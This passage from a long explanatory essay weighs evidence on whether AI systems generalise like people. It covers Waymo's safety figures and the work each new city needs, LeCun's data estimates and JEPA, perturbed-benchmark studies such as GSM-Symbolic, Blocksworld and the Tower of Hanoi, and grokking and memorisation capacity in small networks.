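For crashes causing serious injury or death the reduction is 95%, which works out at about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts 58.

The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

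The comparison has other limits. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local rate for sober drivers. The figures don't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, although it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. Even so, these problems don't easily explain such large reductions, and the reader who called the cars superhuman has a good case on the streets where they operate.

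That doesn't show how they would cope elsewhere. Hindustan Times reports that some Waymo cars have driven onto flooded roads, and that several got stuck in traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations until their batteries ran out. Another drove towards fireworks. A map doesn't help much with such events, which most people would handle sensibly without practice.

LeCun's 20 hours are also hard to compare with Waymo's mileage. A learner averaging 30 miles an hour would cover 600 miles in that time. Waymo's cars have driven about 450,000 times as far without a driver, but most of those miles were paid work by a system that could already drive. Twenty hours may be enough for a licence, but new drivers crash much more often than experienced adults, so the teenager has not reached Waymo's level of safety. Chollet's measure would compare the practice each needed to reach the same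 skill. Waymo's crash figures don't show how much practice its software needed to drive as well as a newly licensed teenager, though it was surely far more than 600 miles.

### What a new city requires

The work Waymo has to do before its cars can drive in a new place is a better test of generalisation. In Munich, according to Waymo's *Servus München* (2026), staff would first drive the cars manually and make high-definition maps of the streets. The cars would then drive themselves with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo announced the project in August 2026 and hopes to open to the public towards the end of 2027, about 16 months later. WFAE's *Waymo prepares for Charlotte launch as mapping work continues* (2026) reports that technicians in Charlotte spent about a year on the map before the specialist stage.

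Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025* describes Waymo's plan to send about ten cars to each city, with a human operator in each car. San Diego was meant to be relatively easy because it resembled places Waymo already served, and the company wanted to confirm that its system performed well there without much local driving data. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) reports that Waymo planned further testing with a safety driver from early 2026, then driverless rides, first for employees. The public service opened in September, about 19 months after Waymo announced the first test trips.

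A licensed driver from Phoenix, by contrast, can fly to Munich, hire a car and drive away from the airport the same day.

Waymo says the gap is shrinking. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) claims a "generalizable Driver" and says the local peculiarities it has to train for are "becoming fewer with every city". Its product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Fast Company (2025) that experience in Phoenix and San Francisco made Los Angeles faster, and that Austin and then Atlanta were faster still. The crash table fits this, since Austin and Atlanta have crash rates in the same range as the older areas despite far fewer local miles. However, Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, and Waymo prepared for each city separately before opening the service there.

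Neither company statement includes figures. The 16 months in Munich don't show how long the software needs to adapt, because Waymo also has to get permits, hire staff and build depots. A better measure would be how often specialists had to take over during the first week in each new city, before engineers used any local data. If that rate fell from one city to the next, the system would be generalising further, but if it stayed high and fell only after local training, Waymo would mainly be getting better at preparation.

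The distinction may not matter much for Waymo's business, because there are a limited number of large cities and the company can spread the cost of mapping each one over millions of rides. Patel's biologist had only one laboratory and nobody to share the cost with. Driving therefore supports the view that AI can have a large practical effect without learning as people do, but mainly in jobs where many customers need nearly the same thing.

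Waymo's engineers don't rely on learning alone either. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI is not enough for safe driving at scale, because even the best models hallucinate and a car can't start again after a mistake. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cars need several kinds of sensor. In Chollet's ratio, the maps and the engineers' other additions count as built-in knowledge.

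### A child's experience measured in bytes

Like the reader who mentioned the teenager's 17 years of training, LeCun thinks people learn a great deal before they start to drive. He thinks they learn it mostly by watching the world. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world this way than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (reported in Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

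He supports this with a calculation reported in Kiến Thức. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and visual information reaches the brain at about 2 megabytes a second.

Text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

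Kiến Thức rounds the child's total down to nearly 100 terabytes. In another version, reported by Xataka, LeCun put the text at 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. At 3 bytes a token, that would be 90 terabytes. The child's total is still slightly larger, but the two are similar enough that the exact figures don't matter.

The calculation shows that a small child has received a lot of raw data without reading anything. At the same rate, a 17-year-old who has been awake for 68,000 hours has taken in about 490 terabytes through the eyes. The 20 hours of driving that LeCun cites add 0.144 terabytes, about 0.03% of the total. If we count everything the teenager has seen as relevant experience in Chollet's ratio, the teenager learns much less efficiently than the 20 hours suggest.

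LeCun can accept this. According to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, his explanation is that teenagers already have an internal model of physics. They know what will happen if they steer into a wall, so they don't need to learn it by crashing. They need the 20 hours of practice only to learn what is specific to driving.

But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains. A child looking at a blank wall still receives 2 megabytes a second, nearly all of it repetition, whereas a page of text may summarise years of someone else's observations. Children born blind miss almost all visual data and still learn to talk and reason. So the calculation doesn't show that vision contains more useful knowledge than text, or that a system needs vision to become generally intelligent.

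It doesn't show that more video would solve the problem either. Four thousand taxis record 16,000 hours in four hours of driving, so Waymo's fleet can record as many hours in an afternoon as a four-year-old has been awake. Musk's company Tesla collects recordings from its customers' cars, presumably the "billions of hours" LeCun had in mind, yet the Los Angeles Times says its driverless service is nowhere near Waymo's scale. Streets are less varied than a child's surroundings, and children can pick things up and drop them to see what happens. The method of learning may also matter, and LeCun proposes changing it.

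### Predicting representations instead of words or pixels

LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He says they retrieve answers and don't invent them. He also argues that a model writing one token at a time accumulates errors, like an agent working through a fifty-step job. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a way to build a "world model", which is a network that predicts how a situation will develop.

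One might train such a network to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel. But nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and the network would spend much of its capacity trying. A JEPA first turns the video into a representation, a list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable detail. During training, developers hide part of a video and adjust the network to reduce

error = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

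Here x is the visible part of the video and y is the complete video. The encoder E produces representations, and the predictor P estimates the representation of the hidden part. E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that provides the right answer for that part. The network could make prediction trivially easy by giving every video the same representation. Using a slow copy that the error doesn't adjust directly helps to prevent this.

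Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 in this way on over a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements, to predict the results of actions. A person gives the system a photograph of the goal. The system predicts the results of many short sequences of movements and picks the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the photograph. It carries out the first movement, looks again and replans. Prediction errors could accumulate here too, but frequent replanning limits them.

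*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on arms in two laboratories, without any training on data from either:

| Task | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 80% |
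| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The rooms were new to the system, but the training videos showed the same type of arm, so the tests were fairly close to familiar cases. Every score is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per task in each laboratory. With so few attempts, chance may explain why the arms apparently did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one. For the longer tasks, people also supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, such as the object in the gripper, so some of the planning was done by people.

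These results give LeCun some support, since 62 hours is only about three times a learner driver's practice. He thinks the teenager learns in roughly the same way, by watching for a long time and then acting for a short time. But a million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can grasp a box, so the approach is not yet close to a child's efficiency. In March 2026, AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion in funding to develop the approach, before shipping any product.

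Other developers start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures and train it to produce robot movements as well. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that such a model, π0.5, could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its training included about 400 hours of practice data from household robots in roughly 100 homes. With training data from that many homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. Data from the web helped most when the robot had to identify unfamiliar kinds of object. This is evidence that learning from text and pictures can carry over to physical work. However, household chores and V-JEPA 2's tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and a result from 2025 is weak evidence of what the best robots can do now.

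In September 2026, three computer scientists tested whether general-purpose models could drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course in a car park. *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the test, called DrivingBench. The models received data on the car's position and controls and sent back steering and braking commands, while a person kept a foot over the brake. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, taking five minutes to cover less than 500 feet at about one mile an hour. Most attempts by the other models failed at the first corner, usually because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

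Astra's success at the ARC-AGI puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that it can drive well. But the failures were mostly in perception, and nobody gave the models 20 hours of lessons. A teenager may also drive badly on a first attempt in a car park. To test LeCun's claim properly, the researchers would have to let a model practise for as long as the teenager and then compare how well the two drive.

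## Altered textbook problems as a test of reciting against reasoning

Outsiders can't tell how closely the tasks in tests of office work and driving resemble a model's training data. Some researchers try to get round this by altering textbook problems of a kind that models solve well. They change surface details, such as the wording or numbers, but keep the reasoning needed to solve them, and see whether accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall if a model relies on patterns tied to the usual details, but stay about the same if the model works through the steps.

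Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used problems like this one:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | The same, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. |
| Correct answer | 190 | 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. The added detail about size doesn't change the calculation, so the model only has to ignore it. The nested-fraction version of the class problem was a different test because it required a new calculation.

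### Addition in base 9

In an earlier set of tests, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, including programming, chess and guitar chords, but kept the general method. In the arithmetic task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. You still add each column and carry, but you carry at nine instead of ten, so 46 + 25 is 71 in ordinary arithmetic and 72 in base 9.

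GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It could mostly follow the instructions, since 90% of the time it correctly named the next number in base 9. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9 or base 11 (56.5%), although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that familiarity with the base mattered. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a short program's output also fell, from 73.5% to 24.8%, when the programming language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0.

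GPT-4 scored well above chance on most of the altered tasks, and Wu and colleagues did not conclude that it only recited. They thought that reciting and reasoning lay on a continuum. Worked examples in the prompt also helped a lot. GPT-4 got 48% of the base-9 sums right with one example, 80% with four and 88% with sixteen. In-context learning therefore closed most of the gap with fairly few examples.

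### New numbers and useless facts

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, the collection that includes the class problem, turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions from each template. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant clause like the one about small kiwis. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the tested models answered correctly. Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B are small models. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early "reasoning model", a type that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers.

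| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on the typical altered set, perhaps because some of the originals were in their training data. But the differences are often small, and a score on only 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points for a model that gets 87% right. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a test, proposed by critics, that allows for error in that score.

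The effect of the irrelevant clause is much too large to be due to chance. It lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and o1-preview's by about 15. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause to the prompt did not help several of the models, though it helped some weaker ones a great deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models turn statements into operations because similar statements in their training data required it. In one example, o1-preview had to work out the cost of some school supplies at today's prices. It took 10% off because the problem mentioned that prices had been lower last year.

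Some wrong answers to the altered problems are plain mistakes, but others may come from a reasonable guess about what the question meant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but textbook problems rarely include facts that don't matter, so a sensible reader might think the "if" was there for a reason.

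### Planning problems in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 such problems with three to five blocks, and 600 disguised problems with the same logic but different words for the moves and the relations between blocks.

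Before o1-preview, the best model solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and no model solved 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back. A system that could both translate and plan should have done much better. These results are probably the clearest evidence in these studies that models of that generation depended on familiar wording.

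o1-preview then solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The same thing happened with Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages, where *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gives o1-preview 94% on ordinary problems and 52% on disguised ones. OpenAI had not published how it built the model, but Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that reinforcement learning had taught it to choose useful steps of reasoning.

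The model was still unreliable. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54, all necessarily wrong.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had not overcome this sort of limit. They tested the models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n disks stacked on the first in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

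To move n disks, you first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, though the method stays the same. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight and soon got almost nothing right. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

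Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. But a sudden collapse in the score doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. As in the fifty-step office job, small slips add up, and the chance of a perfect solution falls quickly with length:

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
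| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% |

A solver that gets one move in a hundred wrong would appear to collapse at about the puzzle size where the models did. With ten disks, it would make its first mistake at about move 100 on average, which is roughly what Shojaee and colleagues found. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude sometimes failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

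Shojaee and colleagues tested a related objection by rerunning one model, DeepSeek-R1, so that it always chose the most probable next token instead of picking partly at random. It still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes when its most probable next token is wrong.

Critics also argued that the larger puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. This was true of the largest ones, since most of the models were limited to 64,000 tokens and a solution for 15 disks would take more than 160,000, even at five tokens a move. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution easily fits and the first mistake usually came within about 50 moves.

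*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a different test, which asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In preliminary trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did this with very high accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory. Still, the result fits their finding that giving models the algorithm made no difference. Apparently, the models could produce the method but not follow it step by step for hundreds of moves.

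Whether this counts as a failure to generalise depends on what one wants from the system. A solver with general reasoning should be able to apply a known rule to a larger case, and these models often couldn't. But an agent that can write and run programs could use one to move the disks, and that would be good enough under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools to test the model's own reasoning.

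A further objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticised the original experiments for including unsolvable puzzles, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

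The small River Crossing puzzles may be better evidence for memorisation than the large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Claude could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong at about the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing with three or more pairs. But the gap could also arise because River Crossing takes some trial and error, while someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for the next move.

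### How newer models do

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the disguise experiment on much harder problems, and their results now include a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems from eight kinds of planning puzzle, including some Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. The disguised versions replaced every name with a random string, and the models could not use tools. For comparison, they ran conventional planning programs, which don't depend on what the names mean.

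| Solver | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The best of these models no longer fail nearly all the disguised problems, and do only slightly worse on them than on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro still writes much more reasoning when the names are meaningless, so the disguise does make the problems harder for it. Some kinds of puzzle remain hard for it even without a disguise. In Rovers, for instance, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while one of the conventional planners solved 34.

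GPT-5 wrote one correct plan of 1,729 steps for a different puzzle, which is longer than the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for ten disks. A single plan doesn't show that GPT-5 would solve the Tower of Hanoi, but it makes a general inability to write long, exact sequences unlikely.

The best models of 2024 were already only slightly sensitive to new names and numbers. The large losses from irrelevant clauses and the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi occurred in models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show whether current models have the same weaknesses. Anyone forecasting slow progress from such failures should allow for how quickly models improved on disguised problems.

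### Whether people would do better

A drop in accuracy on altered problems shows that a model lacks a human ability only if people's accuracy would not drop similarly. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse when short of time, but expect that they could solve the altered problems given enough time to think and check their work. They did not test this hypothesis on people. Similarly, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names in a problem, but they did not compare the models with schoolchildren.

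Changing the names in a problem surely wouldn't lower people's accuracy. It's less obvious how well people would do if they had to write out a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi by hand, or solve Blocksworld problems with the words replaced by random strings. A fair experiment would give people the same problems, with pen and paper and plenty of time, and compare the fall in their accuracy with the fall in the models'. If the two were equal, the altered problems would simply be harder, and the drop would tell us little about how models differ from people.

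Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. The 2025 questions were therefore probably no harder, and the models may have done better on the 2024 questions because they had seen them in training. Two exams are not much evidence, but comparing human and model scores separates the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity, which is impossible with model scores alone.

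### When the test enters the training data

Researchers call it contamination when test questions get into a model's training data. Putting new numbers into a question template keeps a model from reciting stored answers, but developers can still train it on that type of question. Once a paper about irrelevant clauses is public, for example, they can train their models on problems that contain them. A later model's higher score might then come from better reasoning in general, or only from practice at ignoring such clauses.

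Valmeekam and colleagues tried to check for contamination by disguising the problems in a new way, with random strings. o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, as one would expect if the published disguise had been in its training data. But they also changed the prompt from English to a formal planning language, which may account for some of the fall.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised puzzles disguised with random strings. It identified Sokoban, for example, from a grid with things to push. It consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle and never named the other four. If stored knowledge of particular puzzles explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its total more on the four it didn't recognise. But the total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134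 on the others.

This is fairly good evidence that the model does more than recall known puzzles, although it may have recognised some without its output showing it. Recognising Sokoban under random names is also a kind of abstraction. The model may still be retrieving a stored template, but it has to find that template by the puzzle's structure instead of its words. Researchers can more easily measure how far such templates apply beyond the training examples in small networks, where they can know all the training data.

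## Small networks with known training data, and when memorising turns into a rule

A researcher who trains a small network from scratch can list every example in its training data. If the network then answers a question that isn't on the list, it can't be recalling the answer. Small networks also take little enough compute to train hundreds of times with one thing changed, and are simple enough that people can sometimes work out from the weights how a network gets its answers. The tasks are much easier than anything people want from AGI, so these experiments are better evidence about what makes neural networks generalise than about how well the largest models do it.

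### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after twelve. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 60 + 70 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The complete addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the table, about 3,830 entries, and tested it on the rest. The network was a transformer, like most language models, but had only one layer. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 61 comes after 60.

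The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on, as it would if it had only memorised the 3,830 training answers. Its test accuracy stayed low for thousands more passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were the first to report that a network can generalise long after it has memorised its training data. In their most dramatic example, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached close to perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to reach similar accuracy on the other half. Results at 10,000 steps would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

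The test questions in these experiments were fairly similar to the training questions. Nanda's network was trained on dozens of sums containing each of the 113 numbers, and only the pairings were new. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalisation. Still, recall alone can't explain the network's correct answers. A network that ignored the order of the two numbers could answer 70 + 60 from a stored answer to 60 + 70, but that would help with only about 30% of the test questions.

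### The rule inside the network

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer, much as you could add 60 and 70 by moving the clock's hand 60 places and then 70 more.

The angle for a number a is w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. If k is 1, each number is one 113th of a turn further round than the one before. If k is 14, it is 14 of those steps further round. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

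cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

A similar identity brings in c, a candidate answer, so that each of the 113 candidates gets a score made of terms like this:

cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is zero or exactly k turns. For a wrong answer, the angle is never a whole number of turns, so the cosine is below 1.

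A single term would separate right from wrong answers rather poorly. With k = 1, for example, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely added terms for five values of k. If we give the five equal weight, the scores come out like this:

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
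| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| One too high | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Eight too high | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

An answer that is eight too high gets almost the full score on the first term, but other terms lower its total. Only the correct answer gets the full score on all five terms.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The network was therefore applying one rule to the whole table, including the 70% left out of its training data.

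Other networks can learn similar rules. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures, with the same delay and similar periodic features. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same sums.

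These results count against the idea that neural networks can only interpolate between stored examples. The 113 symbols started with no order, so the network had nothing to interpolate between until training arranged them in circles. But by Chollet's measure the network learned very inefficiently, because it went through 3,830 examples about 10,000 times to learn something a person could pick up from a short explanation using a clock.

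### Why the rule replaces the stored answers

The usual explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In effect, training tries to make this total as small as possible:

error on the training data + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Early in training, memorising is the quickest way to reduce the error. Once the network gets all its training questions right, the first part of the total is close to zero whether it uses stored answers or the rule, so the second part makes the difference. Stored answers take separate adjustments for thousands of entries, while the rule uses the same five frequencies for all of them. The rule therefore gives the same answers with smaller weights, and the penalty gradually shifts the network towards it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives much the same account.

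It also explains why the amount of data matters so much. Each extra training example requires a larger lookup table but not a more complex rule. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappeared, and training and test error fell together. At the other extreme, Power and colleagues trained a network on a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When it had only 25–30% of the full table of combinations, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%.

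Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured this across 384 training set-ups for modular arithmetic. If D is the amount of data and H the width of the network, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to

D^(−2.04) × H^(−0.27)

with the other settings fixed. Doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, but doubling the width made it come only about 1.2 times sooner. The full formula accounts for 73% of the variation, so it is a rough guide even for these small networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) similarly treats grokking as a race between the time it takes to memorise and the time it takes to generalise.

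The sudden jump in test accuracy hides more gradual learning. Nanda and colleagues tested how much the network's training performance depended on the five key frequencies by removing them at each point in the training run. It didn't depend on them for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it depended on them increasingly, but test accuracy barely changed. Over the next few thousand passes the stored answers faded and test accuracy rose sharply. A flat benchmark score can therefore hide progress towards a rule. But the researchers could see this progress only because they already knew the final rule, so their method doesn't predict when a larger model will make a similar jump.

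Weight decay is only part of the explanation. Nanda's networks never grokked without it or some similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' million-step example used none. Adding weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed, compared with most other changes they tried. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace the delay more generally to the size of the weights. They produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it for arithmetic, so the long delay seems to depend on how the network is trained.

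The networks never learned some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. The formula is short, but the networks didn't learn it within the limit of 100,000 steps, so evidently a network won't always learn a rule just because the rule is simple.

### How much a model can store

A different reason for a language model to learn shared patterns is that its training data may be far too large to store. Testing this requires a way to measure how much a model has memorised. A model can produce a text from its training data without having memorised it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will give the 31-digit value of 2^100 correctly whether or not it saw the answer in training.

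Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation in terms of compression. Their measure for a text x is

memorised bits = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that someone could write with access to whatever comes after the bar. The reference is a model that knows the general patterns in such texts but not, as far as possible, this particular one. A model that gives a text probability p lets you compress it to about −log₂(p) bits. If the reference gives some sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024, it takes 10 bits to write down. If the trained model gives it 1 in 4, it takes only 2, so the model has memorised 8 bits about that sentence.

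Morris and colleagues first trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could store about 5,000 of these 64-token strings. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each weight raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

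The next experiments used ordinary text, which contains patterns that models can learn. Models memorised the training texts until the data exceeded their capacity. After that, they memorised less of each text and performed better on new text. One theory is that a model without room to store each example separately has to save space by sharing information between examples. With very large datasets, the models could still complete some training passages word for word, but no more often than passages they had never seen.

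One model they mention has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text. That part is not a random sample, because models are more likely to repeat passages that occur many times in the training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, and also found that larger models memorise more.

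This rules out the crudest version of the claim that language models only memorise. It doesn't settle the dispute with Chollet, because Morris and colleagues count any pattern that helps with other texts as generalisation. The stored template for working out fractions of a school class would count, though Chollet would call using it memorisation. Their result shows that large models must learn reusable patterns, but those patterns may still be narrow.

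Lack of space also can't explain Nanda's results. That network had roughly 226,000 weights, which at 3.6 bits each could hold about 30 times as much information as its training answers contained. It had room to keep its lookup table, but the weight penalty seems to have removed it. The two experiments suggest that developers can encourage generalisation either by giving a network more data than it can store or by using a weight penalty to discourage storage.

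### Combining what a network has learned

Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean will understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it. This is compositional generalisation, the ability to use familiar parts in new combinations. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack it and are therefore poor models of the mind. An agent doing office work would need it, since jobs combine familiar steps in many ways.

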